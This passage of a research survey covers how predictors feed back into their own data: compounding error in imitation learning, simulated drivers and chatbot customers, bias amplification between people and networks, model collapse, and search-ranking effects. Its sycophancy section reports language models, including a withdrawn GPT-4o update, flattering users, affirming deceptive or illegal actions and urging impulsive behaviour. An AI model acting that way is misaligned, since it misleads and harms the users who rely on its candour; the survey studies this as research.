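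DAgger finds a predictor with a low error rate in the situations its own predictions lead to, provided three conditions hold. The number of training rounds must grow roughly in proportion to the length of the sequence. The loss must have enough curvature, as in the theory of retraining, and the chosen type of model must be able to fit the expert's answers across all the situations collected. Even then, total error can grow quadratically with the length of the sequence if the predictor cannot recover from its mistakes. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert throughout.

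Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off. A linear predictor used the screen image to set the steering five times a second. Training it on more laps by a human player did not improve its driving, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and it never fell after 15 rounds.

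In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The ordinary predictor often got stuck against an obstacle, which never happened in its training data. DAgger's later rounds included that position, and the predictor learned to get free.

The gain was much smaller for reading handwritten words letter by letter. A predictor that treated each letter separately identified 82% of letters correctly. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. Ross and colleagues point out that the previous prediction affects only a small part of the input. It accounts for 26 of the 154 input values. The other 128 are pixels from the current letter, which stay correct even when the previous prediction is wrong.

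DAgger is hard to apply to most records of human behaviour because step 3 requires people to say what they would do in situations the model reached. Someone playing a racing game can say how they would steer back onto the track, but researchers can't ask thousands of recorded drivers what they would have done from positions they never reached.

### Discrete and continuous actions

Two later results seem to disagree about whether corrections are necessary. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the error of behaviour cloning can sometimes be independent of sequence length. The paper uses the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the recorded action. The log losses of the actions in a sequence add up to the log loss of the whole sequence, so a predictor that minimises this sum is fitted to entire sequences.

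The argument is simplest for a person who follows a fixed rule without randomness. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rules, including the true one, and 10,000 recorded sequences. With at least 95% confidence, every candidate that departs from the true rule in more than 0.1% of sequences will fail to match at least one record. A candidate that fits all the records will therefore predict at least 99.9% of new sequences without any errors, whether they have ten steps or 1,000. The expected loss doesn't depend on sequence length if the loss from a failed sequence has a fixed maximum, and it grows at most linearly with length if every wrong step adds to the loss.

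This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which treats the error rate per step as fixed as sequences get longer. In the example, the error rate per step falls because longer sequences also contain more evidence about the rule. But this requires the same rule to apply at every step. If the rule could differ from step to step, the number of candidates would grow with the length of the sequence, and so would the error. The candidates must also include the true rule, which is doubtful for human behaviour. A driver's choices depend on things no camera records, such as being late for work.

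When actions are continuous quantities, such as steering angles, the error can instead grow exponentially. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct problems in which the error in use is at least proportional to

1.05^T × (error on the expert's data)

until it reaches a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. If a car's distance from its proper path grew at this rate, one centimetre would become 1.3 metres after 100 steps.

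Simchowitz and colleagues use pairs of systems in which the effect of any single disturbance dies away quickly, both when nobody acts and when the expert does. Each system has its own expert, whose actions are safe there but would destabilise the other system. The predictor doesn't know how its system responds to actions, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which of the two systems it is in. A predictor that copies the expert closely may therefore make small deviations grow.

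| | Foster and colleagues | Simchowitz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The predictor can match them exactly, as with words | The predictor can get close but almost never matches them exactly |
| Predictor | The candidates include the true rule, which is the same at every step | A smooth rule, with at most a constant amount of random noise |
| Total cost | Has a fixed maximum | Adds up over the steps |
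| Effect of length | Can disappear | Exponential growth in the worst case, up to a ceiling |

The first row matters most. When actions are continuous, almost every sequence departs from the expert's behaviour somewhere, so counting sequences without mistakes is no longer useful.

Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid the exponential growth of errors. A predictor can plan several actions at a time (action chunking), use a more complicated form of randomness, or learn from expert data that cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking and wider data collection as remedies. In a simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error, but every learned predictor eventually did worse than taking no action. They designed the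 simulated system to be difficult, so the result doesn't show that ordinary traffic behaves the same way.

Language models choose words from a finite list, so Foster and colleagues' analysis fits them better. Many traffic models also use a finite list. They group recorded movements into short standard movements, called motion tokens, and predict the next token much as a language model predicts the next word. But rounding every movement to the nearest token introduces another small error, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this error can also compound exponentially.

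### Simulated traffic

Waymo, a self-driving taxi company, runs a public test of simulated road users, introduced in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023). A predictor receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic, then generates the next eight seconds in 80 steps. It does this 32 times for each scene, with up to 128 road users whose movements affect one another.

The main measure is a realism score between 0 and 1, based on how likely the recorded behaviour is under the simulated futures. It combines three groups of measurements:

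- speeds, accelerations and turning rates
- collisions, distances to other road users and time to collision
- distances to the road edge, leaving the road and, since 2025, traffic-light violations

For each measurement, the test builds a histogram from the simulated futures and finds the probability that the histogram gives to the recorded value. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1. For example, if half of all drivers at a junction turn left and half turn right, it would give the recorded turn a probability of one half.

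Many studies also report the distance between simulated and recorded paths, but this measure can reward unrealistic driving. Suppose half of all drivers pass an obstacle two metres to the left and half pass two metres to the right. A predictor that always drives straight into the obstacle is two metres from every recorded path. One that picks a side at random matches the recorded path half the time and is four metres off otherwise, so its average error is also two metres. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) notes that models designed to forecast paths often perform poorly when developers adapt them for simulation.

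Researchers can't ask the recorded drivers for corrections, so *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (2024) uses the recorded path instead. The model continues from its own output, but at each step the method takes the model's K most likely movements and picks the one that stays closest to the recording. The method then trains the model to stay near the recorded path from the positions it has reached. The recording is a useful guide only while the simulated car remains fairly near it.

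The resulting model ranked first on Waymo's leaderboard. The paper also tested the method on a predictor that controlled a single car with continuous actions. The method improved every metric except average distance from the recorded path, on which a fine-tuning method that always followed one deterministic path did better. The paper attributes this to the deterministic method's averaging of different possible manoeuvres, as in the obstacle example.

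Pei and colleagues added a stage that trains directly on the realism score. Their model, SMART-R1, generates a complete scene, and training makes the movements in that scene more likely if it scores above 0.77 and less likely if it scores below. A penalty limits how far the model can move from its earlier version. A final round of closed-loop fine-tuning on recordings brings it closer to real behaviour again. SMART-R1 scored 0.7858, the highest on the leaderboard when they submitted it. The full sequence of stages did better than either kind of fine-tuning alone.

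For comparison, SUMO, a simulator with hand-written driving rules, scored 0.653 in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). The gap of 0.13 is only a rough guide, because SUMO's score comes from the 2024 version of the test and Waymo changed the metrics in 2025. *RLFTSim* (2026) recalculates older models' scores with the 2025 weights, but gives them a perfect mark for traffic lights, which the earlier tests didn't measure, so this may overstate their scores but can't understate them.

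A higher score also becomes weaker evidence of realism once developers train on the score itself, as RLFTSim does too. A model could improve on the measured quantities and get worse on others. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that the official score covers only selected road users, mostly those with long recordings, so it also measures how often all moving road users collide, leave the road or break traffic rules. Eight seconds is also short for studying compounding error, because a car could still be drifting slowly towards the verge when the test ends.

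### Simulated users in conversation

Developers of customer-service chatbots often use a language model to play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent must resolve a customer's request. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style and lacked realistic frustration or ambiguity. AI agents succeeded more often with them than with real people, and received more favourable feedback from them.

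*TRACER* (2026) examined why simulated customers seemed non-human. Real customers tend to write briefly and reveal information gradually. Gemini and Doubao models playing customers had "information overload" rates of 78.2% to 87.2%, and rates of mechanical patterns as high as 82.4%. A smaller model trained to control how much it revealed in each turn behaved more like real customers.

A single unrealistic message from a simulated customer can change the rest of the conversation. A real customer might write only that they want to change a flight, so the agent has to ask for the booking number, the new date and whether they will pay a fee. If the simulated customer supplies all three at once, the conversation no longer tests whether the agent asks the right questions. Each later message may look plausible even though few real conversations would have reached that point.

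Judging dialogues one at a time can miss a problem that appears when researchers compare many of them. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares about 1,000 real conversations from 16 areas of use with dialogues in which simulated users attempt the same tasks. The comparison covers eight dimensions. The simulated users had difficulty reproducing some behaviour specific to particular areas.

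*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable and concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when evaluating assistants. Both conclusions could be right for different purposes. If simulated customers raise every agent's success rate by ten percentage points, developers can still tell which agent is best, but they will overestimate how often it succeeds with real customers.

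*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) cites research by Naous and colleagues arguing that better assistants make worse simulators of people. It also cites evidence of persona drift, in which a model gradually stops behaving like the person it is playing. This drift could be a form of compounding error, since the model generates each reply from text that includes its earlier replies.

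A simulated customer may be equally over-cooperative in the first message and the tenth, in which case the error isn't compounding. Comparing whole dialogues can't distinguish this constant error from one that grows. Researchers could separate the two by having the model write the tenth message twice, once after nine turns of a real conversation and once after nine turns it had helped generate. If the second version is less realistic, and the difference is larger than in the same test at the third message, the errors are compounding.

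## Controlled experiments on learning from a predictor's output

In simulated traffic and conversation, a predictor receives its own output as input. People may also learn from a predictor's output and later supply the answers that developers use to train the next one. Laboratory experiments on this loop can separately measure how much a model amplifies a tendency in people's answers and how far people then move towards the model's answers.

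### A small bias in judging faces

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of controlled experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main one, people saw an array of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had made each face by blending a sad and a happy expression, so they knew the right answer. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad.

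In the first stage, 50 people judged 100 arrays each and answered "more sad" for 53% of them, a bias of three percentage points. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of them sad. The network answered "more sad" for 65%. The same network, trained on the correct answers, was 96% accurate and had a bias of only one point, so the network's design doesn't explain the result.

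In the third stage, 50 new participants first judged 150 arrays alone and answered "more sad" for 49.9% of them. They then judged 300 more in six blocks. For each array they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed their own 33% of the time.

Participants' first answers are more informative, because they gave them before seeing the network's answer for that array. These also shifted toward "more sad", which averaged 56% of first answers and rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last. Participants had therefore learned something from the network and weren't just copying it. The experiment doesn't establish whether the faces looked sadder to them or they had decided that "more sad" was usually the better guess. Guessing that way would be sensible if they thought the network was good at the task,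 since they earned a bonus for performing well.

Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. Participants in the second stage saw 100 answers from the first group and then judged ten new arrays on their own. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly different from the first group's 53%. Another 50 people then saw these participants' answers. In two further versions, the researchers misled participants about where the answers came from.

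| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" answers, first to last block | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | A network | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| Network | A person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| People | A network | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| People | A person | 51.5% on average, no clear trend | 11% |

Both the source and the label affected how much people learned. Participants were much more willing to change an answer when they believed that a computer disagreed with them, even if the answers really came from people. But the human answers had a bias of only about five points, so participants had less bias to learn. In every version, participants ended up no more biased, on average, than the answers they saw. The bias grew when the network learned from people, and people then moved part of the way towards the network.

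The network multiplied the original bias by five, from 3 points to 15. Over the six blocks, participants moved about 40% of the way from their baseline to the network's rate, which corresponds to a feedback strength of 0.4. One pass therefore multiplied the bias by 5 × 0.4 = 2, from 3 points to 6. If both factors stayed the same, the bias would double with every pass until it approached its maximum. But Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on the new answers, so nobody knows whether the factors would stay the same.

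### Larger biases and accurate algorithms

In a second experiment, the researchers set the bias themselves. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of 100 moving dots were going from left to right. Participants worked with three simple algorithms for 30 trials each. One was always correct, and one overestimated by 25 points on average. The third made errors as large as the biased one's, but in both directions. Participants had to decide how much weight to give an algorithm's answer before they saw it, so they couldn't copy it.

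After working with the biased algorithm, people overestimated by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 before. They adopted about 8% of its bias, a much weaker response than in the faces experiment. Another 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5.0 points and rose by about one point per block. The noisy algorithm produced no significant bias, although its errors were just as large. The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5.

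Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. This matters for the feedback loop because people who don't notice an influence are unlikely to correct for it.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. When Glickman and Sharot prompted it for photographs of financial managers, 85% of the images were of White men. Participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. In a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28% to 27%.

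This test used a real system and images that appeared for only 1.5 seconds each, about as long as people look at a picture on a phone. But participants made their second set of choices in the same session, and Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that they don't know how long any of these effects last. A bias that disappears overnight would hardly affect the records used for retraining, unless people saw such images every day.

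### Why the network enlarged the bias

Glickman and Sharot trained the network on other sets of answers to find out why its bias was five times as large as people's. They varied how much the answers depended on the faces, while the bias in every set was about three points.

| Training answers | Bias in the training answers | Bias in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "more sad" | 3 points | 3 points |
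| Participants' answers, 63% of them correct | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random, with 53% "more sad" | 3 points | 50 points |

With nearly correct answers, the network could learn from the faces, and the bias stayed at three points. With random answers, the faces did not help predict the answer, so the best strategy was to output "more sad" every time, which would be right for 53% of the training answers. A network that output "more sad" at random for 53% of the arrays would be right only 0.53² + 0.47², or 50.2%, of the time. Training for accuracy therefore turned a three-point bias into a "more sad" output for every array. The faces partly predicted people's real answers, and the resulting bias was in between.

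Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, explain what happens when such a model's answers enter its own training data. They imagine photographs of female health workers that don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse. Two thirds of the labels are "nurse", so a model that always outputs the most likely label will call every woman a nurse. If the data start with 3,000 photographs and users then post 3,000 more with the model's labels, the share of "nurse" labels rises from 67% to 83%, and a retrained model would assign "nurse" an even higher probability.

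A model that labels a random two thirds of the new photographs as nurses would leave the share at 67%, but on average only 56% of its labels would be right, instead of 67%. Developers who compare models only by accuracy would therefore choose the one that enlarges the majority.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in a model's output stays close to the bias in its training data. Calibration usually concerns predicted probabilities instead. A model can correctly estimate a 67% chance that each woman is a nurse and still fail their test by labelling all of them as nurses.

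Their stability theorem gives a limit on how far the bias can grow. In each round, people label m new examples in the same way as before, the current model labels k more, and developers retrain on everything collected so far. Let B₀ be the bias in people's labels, B_t the bias of the model after t rounds, and δ the most that one round of training can change the bias. Then, on average,

|B_t − B₀| ≤ ((m + k)/m) · δ

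The bias can grow to at most 2δ if the model labels half of the new examples, and to at most 5δ if it labels 80%. These limits follow from the formula for accumulating error, c/(1 − b), where c is the error added each round, δ, and b is the feedback strength, which here is the model's share of new labels, k/(m + k).

The theorem requires that the mixture of photographs stays the same, that δ doesn't increase as the data grow, and that people go on labelling as they did before the model existed. Glickman and Sharot's participants changed how they labelled, so the theorem may underestimate the growth when the people who supply new labels also see the model's output.

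#### Tests with image classifiers

Taori and Hashimoto first tested the theorem on pictures of animals and vehicles. Half of the pictures showed dogs. They began with 50,000 images and added 5,000 each round. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. The models became more accurate as the data grew, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

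The result was stable even though the classifier always output its most likely label. Taori and Hashimoto explain this with an earlier finding about networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. When such a network can't determine the right label for new images, it tends to output labels in about the same proportions as in the training data. Glickman and Sharot's network evidently didn't do this with random answers, since it gave the same answer to every array.

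The second test used photographs of people doing things such as cooking. The researchers selected activities for which 60% to 80% of the people in the data were women, or about 70% overall. The first model already labelled 90% as women. With δ at about 20 points, the theorem's limit was too high to be useful, and the bias grew. After 16 rounds, the models labelled 97% as women when they supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when they supplied half. For activities that mostly showed men, the share of people labelled as men grew.

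### Language models and generated text

A language model is also a predictor of human behaviour. Developers fit it to text that people wrote, and it estimates the probability of each possible next token, a word or part of a word. A program generates text by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. Some of this text ends up on the web, where developers collect data for later models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that, among more than five million pages examined, the share containing generated text rose from almost none before 2022 to nearly 25% by August 2026. The share was lowest among the pages most central to the web's network of links.

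The method of picking tokens matters for the same reason as the choice of labels. Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2, a small language model, complete sentences and retrained it for 13 rounds, with 80% of the new text coming from the model. One version drew each token at random from the likely candidates, while the other used beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetition. With random draws, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding their estimate of the theorem's limit.

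They also found that training the model for five times as long, until it nearly memorised its training text, stabilised beam search and reduced repetition, lowering the final count from 5.7 to 0.8. But the longer training also made the model far worse at predicting new human text, raising its perplexity from 32 to 599. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 32 means it does about as well as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens.

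#### Model collapse

The most prominent warning came from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They define model collapse as a process in which successive generations of models, each trained on the last one's output, represent the original data less and less accurately. In early collapse, rare content disappears. In late collapse, the output barely resembles the original data and is often much less varied.

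Rare content can disappear even if every model fits its training data perfectly. Suppose people use a phrase in a share q of sentences, and each generation trains on M sentences from the previous model. The chance that the phrase is missing from the first set is

(1 − q)^M

Suppose each new model is trained only on M sentences sampled from the previous one. A phrase that occurs on average once in every M sentences has about a 37% chance of being missing from the sample. A model that fits the sample perfectly then gives the phrase a probability of zero, and the phrase can never return without new human text. A phrase ten times as common has only a 0.005% chance of disappearing in the first round, but every phrase except one will eventually be lost.

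Late collapse can take much longer. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous curve, the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. The typical variance halves after about 69 generations with 100 samples per generation, and after about 690 with 1,000 samples.

In practice, models have two further kinds of error that don't disappear with more data. A model may be too simple to represent the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, or training may fail to find the best fit.

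Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on a language model with 125 million parameters, which they first trained on encyclopaedia articles. For each passage of 64 tokens, the model then generated the next 64, and the researchers used this output to train the next generation. Performance on real text declined. In one example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about the design of medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced.

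The generated text contained many repeated phrases. When the researchers penalised repetition, perplexity doubled. They had used beam search, which looks for the most probable text, and this may have caused some of the repetition, as it did in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. In a second version of the experiment, they mixed 10% of the original data into each generation's training set, and performance declined only slightly.

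#### Replacing data and adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues replaced all or most of the human text in each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that data on the web accumulate instead. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Each generation of models produced a new set of stories as large as the original. The researchers either replaced the old stories with the new ones or added the new ones to all the earlier ones.

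When the researchers replaced the earlier stories with the new ones, the error on held-out original stories rose with each generation, even when the program drew tokens at random from the model's full distribution. The error rose faster when the program favoured more likely tokens. When the researchers added the new stories to the earlier ones instead, the error stayed the same or fell.

The accumulated dataset also grew every round, which could have explained the difference. To check this, the researchers replaced the old stories with ever larger sets of generated ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories helped independently of the dataset's size.

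They explain the result with a sequence of simple linear models. Let c be the expected squared error from fitting the first one. If developers replace the data each time, every generation adds another c to the squared error. If they keep all the data, the newest batch is only 1/i of the total in generation i, so the batch's random errors shift the fit by 1/i as much and add c/i² to the squared error. The table gives the totals for c = 1. The totals for accumulated data are upper limits.

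| Generations | Data replaced | Data replaced by ever larger generated sets | Original and generated data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but the bound is above the first model's error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) stresses that too much generated data can make the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

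The experiments also have limits as evidence about human writing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so even the "real" data came from language models. The models trained in the experiments were tiny by commercial standards. Accumulation also worked less well for pictures of faces, where the error still rose slowly and the model stopped generating details such as glasses, although it continued to produce both men and women.

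#### How much fresh human text is enough

In his analysis of language models, Hardt treats fresh human text as the stable signal and assumes that each model fits its training data exactly. Let P* be the distribution of human text, P_t the distribution that the current model generates, and λ the share of generated text in the next training set. Then

P_(t+1) − P* = λ · (P_t − P*)

With 10% fresh human text in each round, λ is 0.9 and the gap shrinks by a tenth per round. After 22 rounds it is about a tenth of its original size. The gap still closes eventually if the human share declines slowly, as in 1/10, 1/20, 1/30 and so on, but not if the share halves every round.

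Keeping all the old generated text slows this down, because the errors of earlier models stay in the data. If each round adds fixed amounts of human and generated text to the pool, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to

t^(−r/(r + g))

where r and g are the amounts of human and generated text added. If half of the new text is human, halving the gap eventually takes three times as many further rounds as have already passed. If a tenth is human, it takes about 1,000 times as many. Accumulation protects against rapid decline, but it can make recovery from an early error extremely slow.

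Without fresh human text, Hardt's model does not change. Shumailov and colleagues' models lose rare phrases under the same conditions because their training sets are finite. The two results are compatible because Hardt assumes unlimited data. If every round also adds a new error of up to c, the total error in Hardt's first equation can reach c/(1 − λ), or 10c when 10% of the text is human.

### The dispute over model collapse

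Researchers in 2025 and 2026 largely agreed that a model trained only on its own output gets worse, but they disagreed about how serious the problem is for models trained on a mixture of real and generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small share of generated data can cause collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving. But in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), a language model trained on 10% real text in each round kept most of its diversity and continued to improve on held-out text. With no real text, its diversity fell almost to zero.

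Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) found eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict. For example, "collapse" can mean that the error grows without limit, or that more data no longer reduce it. The paper also argues that the evidence doesn't support predictions of catastrophe.

A model can stop improving with very little damage. Suppose people use a word in 10% of their sentences and a model uses it in 20%. If 0.1% of the training sentences come from the model, the word appears in 10.01% of them. Collecting more data with the same mixture won't remove the error of 0.01 percentage points, but hardly anyone would notice it.

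As a rough estimate from Taori and Hashimoto's limit, the bias could grow to at most 1.33 times the error from one round of training if a quarter of all new training text were generated and people wrote the rest as they always had. The share of web pages containing generated text is only a loose guide to its share of training data, because a page may contain a single generated sentence and developers filter what they collect. People who read a lot of generated text may also begin to write like it, which would make the remaining human text less independent of model output.

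#### Rare content and average quality

Average quality can stay high while rare content disappears. The experiment with 10% real text measured diversity and perplexity over the text as a whole, so it could have missed such a loss. If each round used a million sentences, only 100,000 would be fresh human ones, and a phrase that people use once in a million sentences would be missing from them about 90% of the time. It could return in a later round, but many rounds might pass first.

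*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports a similar unevenness in skills. It compared a language model's performance on school mathematics problems before and after training on accumulated generated data. Training tended to strengthen skills the model already had and weaken those it had barely learned, a loss that an average score could hide.

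Filtering generated text for quality doesn't necessarily prevent a loss of diversity. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations, such as hospitals, that can't pool their records. If one of them keeps only generated examples that resemble its own incomplete data, it discards cases that are rare in that data but occur elsewhere. The paper proves that such filtering can make diversity fall faster.

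The rare content may be a small language or a dialect. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that speakers of such languages are especially at risk, because they have little real text to offset generated text and because automatic filters may remove authentic but unusual writing. This argument is based on known mechanisms, and its strength depends on how quickly rare content disappears from commercial models. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) offers a way to estimate such risks by measuring a model after one generation and converting the result into a probability that it will lose a rare category within a fixed number of rounds.

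### Models trained on users' approval

Companies usually train language models further after fitting them to human text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If a reward signal reflects users' approval, training can amplify a slight preference, just as the network amplified a slight bias. For example, if 55% of users prefer a flattering reply to a candid one, and nothing in their messages distinguishes them from the other 45%, a model trained only for approval would flatter everyone.

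Sycophancy is excessive agreement with users. Cheng and colleagues published a large experimental study of its effects in *Science* in 2026. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study compared 11 leading models with human respondents and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or illegality. If people had approved of 40% of the actions, for example, the models would have approved of about 60%.

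In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict, possibly because its replies mentioned the other person less often. They also rated the model's replies more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

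These experiments show that people tend to prefer flattering replies. The evidence that training on such preferences makes a commercial model more flattering comes mainly from one incident. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

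OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It had also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback probably made the problem worse.

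OpenAI's standard tests before the release showed good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released it anyway. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had been used in training. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

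OpenAI's account makes it likely that training on approval increased the flattery, but doesn't prove it, because the company changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. An outsider would need to compare versions of the model trained with and without the new reward signal to separate its effect from the effects of the other changes.

Nobody has yet shown that flattered users give feedback that makes the next model more flattering still, which would close the loop. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the effect of further rounds is unknown. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return, but didn't measure whether they did or how their later ratings changed. Glickman and Sharot found that participants' own judgements moved towards the model's, which makes a change in ratings plausible, but they studied judgements of faces and dots rather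 than ratings of advice.

Hopkins and colleagues propose a wider loop in which lonely or distressed people use an agreeable chatbot more and become more dependent on it. They cite a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier and socialised less. But the participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse.

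## Field studies of deployed predictors

Field studies can measure how strongly deployed predictors change the behaviour they record. People can ignore the top search result, for example, and burglars can avoid a street that police have begun to patrol. The size of the effect differs greatly between web searches, policing and schools.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a company can change people's behaviour by changing its predictor. Let z(u) be what user u does under the current predictor, and let z_f(u) be what the same user would do under another predictor, f. The company's performative power is

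P = the maximum, over every f in F, of the average over users of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here F is the set of predictors that the company could deploy, dist measures how different two behaviours are, and E again denotes the average over chance. For example, suppose a video site could switch to either of two new predictors. One would change each user's daily watch time by 5 minutes on average and the other by 12, so the site's performative power is 12 minutes. Increases and decreases both count as change, so P would still be 12 minutes if half the users watched 12 minutes more and the other half 12 minutes less, although total watch time would stay the same.

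Feedback strength, b, is the change in behaviour per unit change in the forecast. Performative power, P, is the most a company could change behaviour using any of the predictors available to it. Hardt and colleagues use P to bound what a company can gain by steering behaviour. If L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with behaviour, the loss after ordinary fitting to past data is at most 4LP above the lowest achievable loss. A company with little performative power therefore has little reason to do anything except learn from its data.

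In a simple market model where people adapt to get a favourable decision, a monopolist had the most power when it could tailor its decisions to each person. When two companies competed with equally good services, each one's power could fall to zero.

Nobody can test every possible predictor on real users, but measuring the effect of any one change gives a lower bound on P. For search advertising, Hardt and colleagues took their estimate from a 2015 study by Narayanan and Kalyanam. A search engine gives its best slot to the advertisement with the highest score, so the study compared advertisements that narrowly won the first slot with others that narrowly missed it. The first slot brought 4.8 more clicks per 1,000 displays, an increase of about 21% over the second slot's average of 23.3.

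### Rearranging search results

Clicks on ordinary search results depend much more strongly on position. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this with an experiment motivated by a European antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service over competitors in search results.

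The researchers wrote a Chrome extension that rearranged search results on the participant's own screen. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, picked an arrangement at random and revealed the page. It left some pages unchanged. On others, it swapped two of the top three results, or removed advertisements and shopping boxes. Because the arrangement was random, differences in clicks between arrangements were due to position, not the quality of the results.

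The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 with 85 participants. The researchers discarded each person's first four days of data, in case people behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. They also discarded clicks on pages that the extension couldn't read reliably. This left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

Google's first result received 43% of clicks in its usual place, 24% when the extension moved it to second place, and about 16% in third place. It therefore got 79% more clicks in first place than in second, which is the figure to compare with the advertising estimate. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when the extension moved it down to third. The effect seemed larger on Bing, but that estimate comes from only about 600 searches.

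Advertisements and shopping boxes added to the effect. On searches that normally produced a shopping box, the first result lost 66% of its clicks when it moved to second place and the page also included shopping boxes and advertisements. This figure is less certain than the others because these searches made up only 3.2% of the data, about 1,500 clicks divided between several arrangements.

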